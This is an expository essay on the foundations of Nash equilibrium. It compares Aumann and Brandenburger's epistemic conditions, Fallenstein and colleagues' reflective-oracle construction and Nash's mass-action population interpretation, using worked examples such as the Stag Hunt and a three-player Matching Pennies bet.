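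Games with three players need stronger assumptions. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players play Matching Pennies while a third, Matt, either takes a guaranteed payoff of 2 or bets that the coins will match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if not. Everyone thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt also thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so he expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. All of this is common knowledge and everyone is rational. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the coins are independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines it.

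To exclude such cases, their theorem for three or more players requires common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior. A common prior means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), later work obtained the same results from somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

With a reflective oracle, Matt's comparison machine runs both opponents' code, and each program makes its own call. The coins match half the time, so with payoffs divided by 3, the machine outputs 1 (bet) with probability (1/2 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/12. This is below 1/2, so the oracle's answer must be to decline.

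Aumann and Brandenburger also give a version for any number of players that doesn't need a common prior or common knowledge of the conjectures. It assumes instead that the players agree in their beliefs about each other and treat the others' actions as independent. They consider this version of limited interest, partly because they find independence "dubious as an assumption" about people's beliefs. For an oracle, independence is part of the definition, and agreement follows because every comparison machine runs the same programs with the same oracle.

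The agents don't need to know that their opponents are rational. If a mechanical device that chose with the same odds replaced hunter 2, hunter 1's comparison machine would output 1 just as often. The result therefore resembles the observation with which Aumann and Brandenburger start, applied to mixed strategies. That observation assumes that each player knows the others' strategies, and here the oracle supplies that knowledge.

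They use an example from everyday bargaining to suggest how someone might know another's beliefs. A car buyer may know a salesman's statistics about his customers, and therefore know what he expects from her. The oracle serves the same purpose as those statistics, but it covers every program and never errs.

### Does the oracle explain why beliefs agree?

If a game has only one equilibrium, players with reflective oracles will have the same beliefs about each other's strategies, even if their oracles differ. They therefore don't have to share a device or a history, but we still have to assume that their oracles are reflective.

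In the Stag Hunt, the hunters agree because they are assumed to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as something that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for players' beliefs about one another. This describes well what the agents have, but does not explain how they got it.

The common prior raises the same difficulty. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, notes that nobody knows how players would arrive at one before the game. Ismail asks whether they could do so by knowing that they are all rational and that all their beliefs will prove correct. These two kinds of mutual knowledge are inconsistent with each other in general, but compatible in two-player zero-sum games.

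Even a common prior is not enough for Nash equilibrium. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) restates a result of Aumann's that also requires the prior to be the distribution produced by the players' independent mixed strategies. Without that condition, the players may be in a correlated equilibrium instead. A reflective oracle provides both the shared probabilities and the independence, but only by assumption.

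### Nash's populations

Nash offered a justification that requires much less of the players. His doctoral thesis gave two interpretations of equilibrium, and *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a Nobel seminar, discusses both. In the first, which Nash called a "rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", rational players who know the whole game play it once.

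In the second, which he called the mass-action interpretation, each position in the game has a large population of participants. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each population plays. The participants needn't know the structure of the game or reason about each other. They only learn from experience which actions give the highest payoffs.

Suppose the share of each population that takes each action is stable. The participants don't collaborate, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of these shares. If people take only the actions with the highest expected payoff, the shares form a Nash equilibrium, even if nobody randomises. In the uneven game of Matching Pennies, for example, a third of the people in player B's position might always show heads and the rest always show tails.

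At the seminar, Jörgen Weibull examined when such populations reach an equilibrium. If people tend to switch to better-than-average actions, including ones that nobody uses yet, any state in which the shares stop changing is a Nash equilibrium. This fails if people only imitate actions already in use. A population that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma would then never discover defection, so it would keep cooperating. The shares may also keep changing forever. Reinhard Selten described a similar result for evolution, where natural selection and mutation lead to a Nash equilibrium in the long run if they converge.

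The population provides much of what the oracle provides. Everyone faces the same odds, and random matching makes the players' actions independent. Their expectations also agree, because they learn from the same population. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if more than 75% of the population hunts it. A population in which 80% hunt the stag would therefore move towards everyone hunting it, while one in which 70% do would move towards hunting hares. Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on its history.

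This explanation needs many rounds of play and a stable population, while the oracle covers a game played only once. But a population can correct a mismatch. A stag hunter who moves to a village of hare hunters goes hungry a few times and then switches to hunting hare. The hunter with the wrong oracle would make the same query on every hunt and get the same answer, because the one-shot theorem gives its agents no way to learn.

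### Are players still special?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for game theory in which players are not special, and they do remove the list of players from the agent's reasoning. In the earlier example, player 1 lays down a penny against a machine that may contain either clockwork or a person, and wins if the coins match. Suppose the clockwork shows heads 70% of the time and player 1 thinks clockwork and a person are equally likely. The person, if there is one, is a best-response agent with the same oracle.

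If the hidden agent shows heads with probability s, player 1's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × s = 0.35 + 0.5s.

Under the only consistent answers, player 1 shows heads half the time and the hidden agent shows heads 30% of the time, so the overall chance of heads is one half. Player 1 gets this result from the usual single query, without first deciding how many players there are. The number of agents matters only for describing the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, which assigns a strategy to each player.

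But each agent still treats itself as special. Its causal model has to mark which part of the world is its own output and specify what would happen if that output were different. The formal requirement is only that the model agree with the world program about the action the agent actually takes. This doesn't guarantee that the model is right about other actions, so someone has to supply the right causal model. In the example where action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, suppose the model wrongly predicts $0 for action 0. The agent then takes action 1 and gets $15, as the model predicts. The requirement is met and the oracle has answered correctly, but the agent gets $5 less than it could have.

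The oracle is also a special object, and the formal model allows the laws of nature to depend on it. Classical game theory starts with strategies and requires them to be mutually consistent, whereas the 2015 construction starts with an oracle whose answers are mutually consistent and derives strategies from it. This approach is more general because the same oracle handles coins, clockwork and people.

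The theorem can therefore fairly be called a foundation for Nash equilibrium in the sense that it shows equilibrium does not require a separate theory of players. But it does not give a reason to expect Nash equilibrium whenever rational players know each other's code. The two hunters with different oracles meet that description, and one still hunts stag while the other hunts hare.
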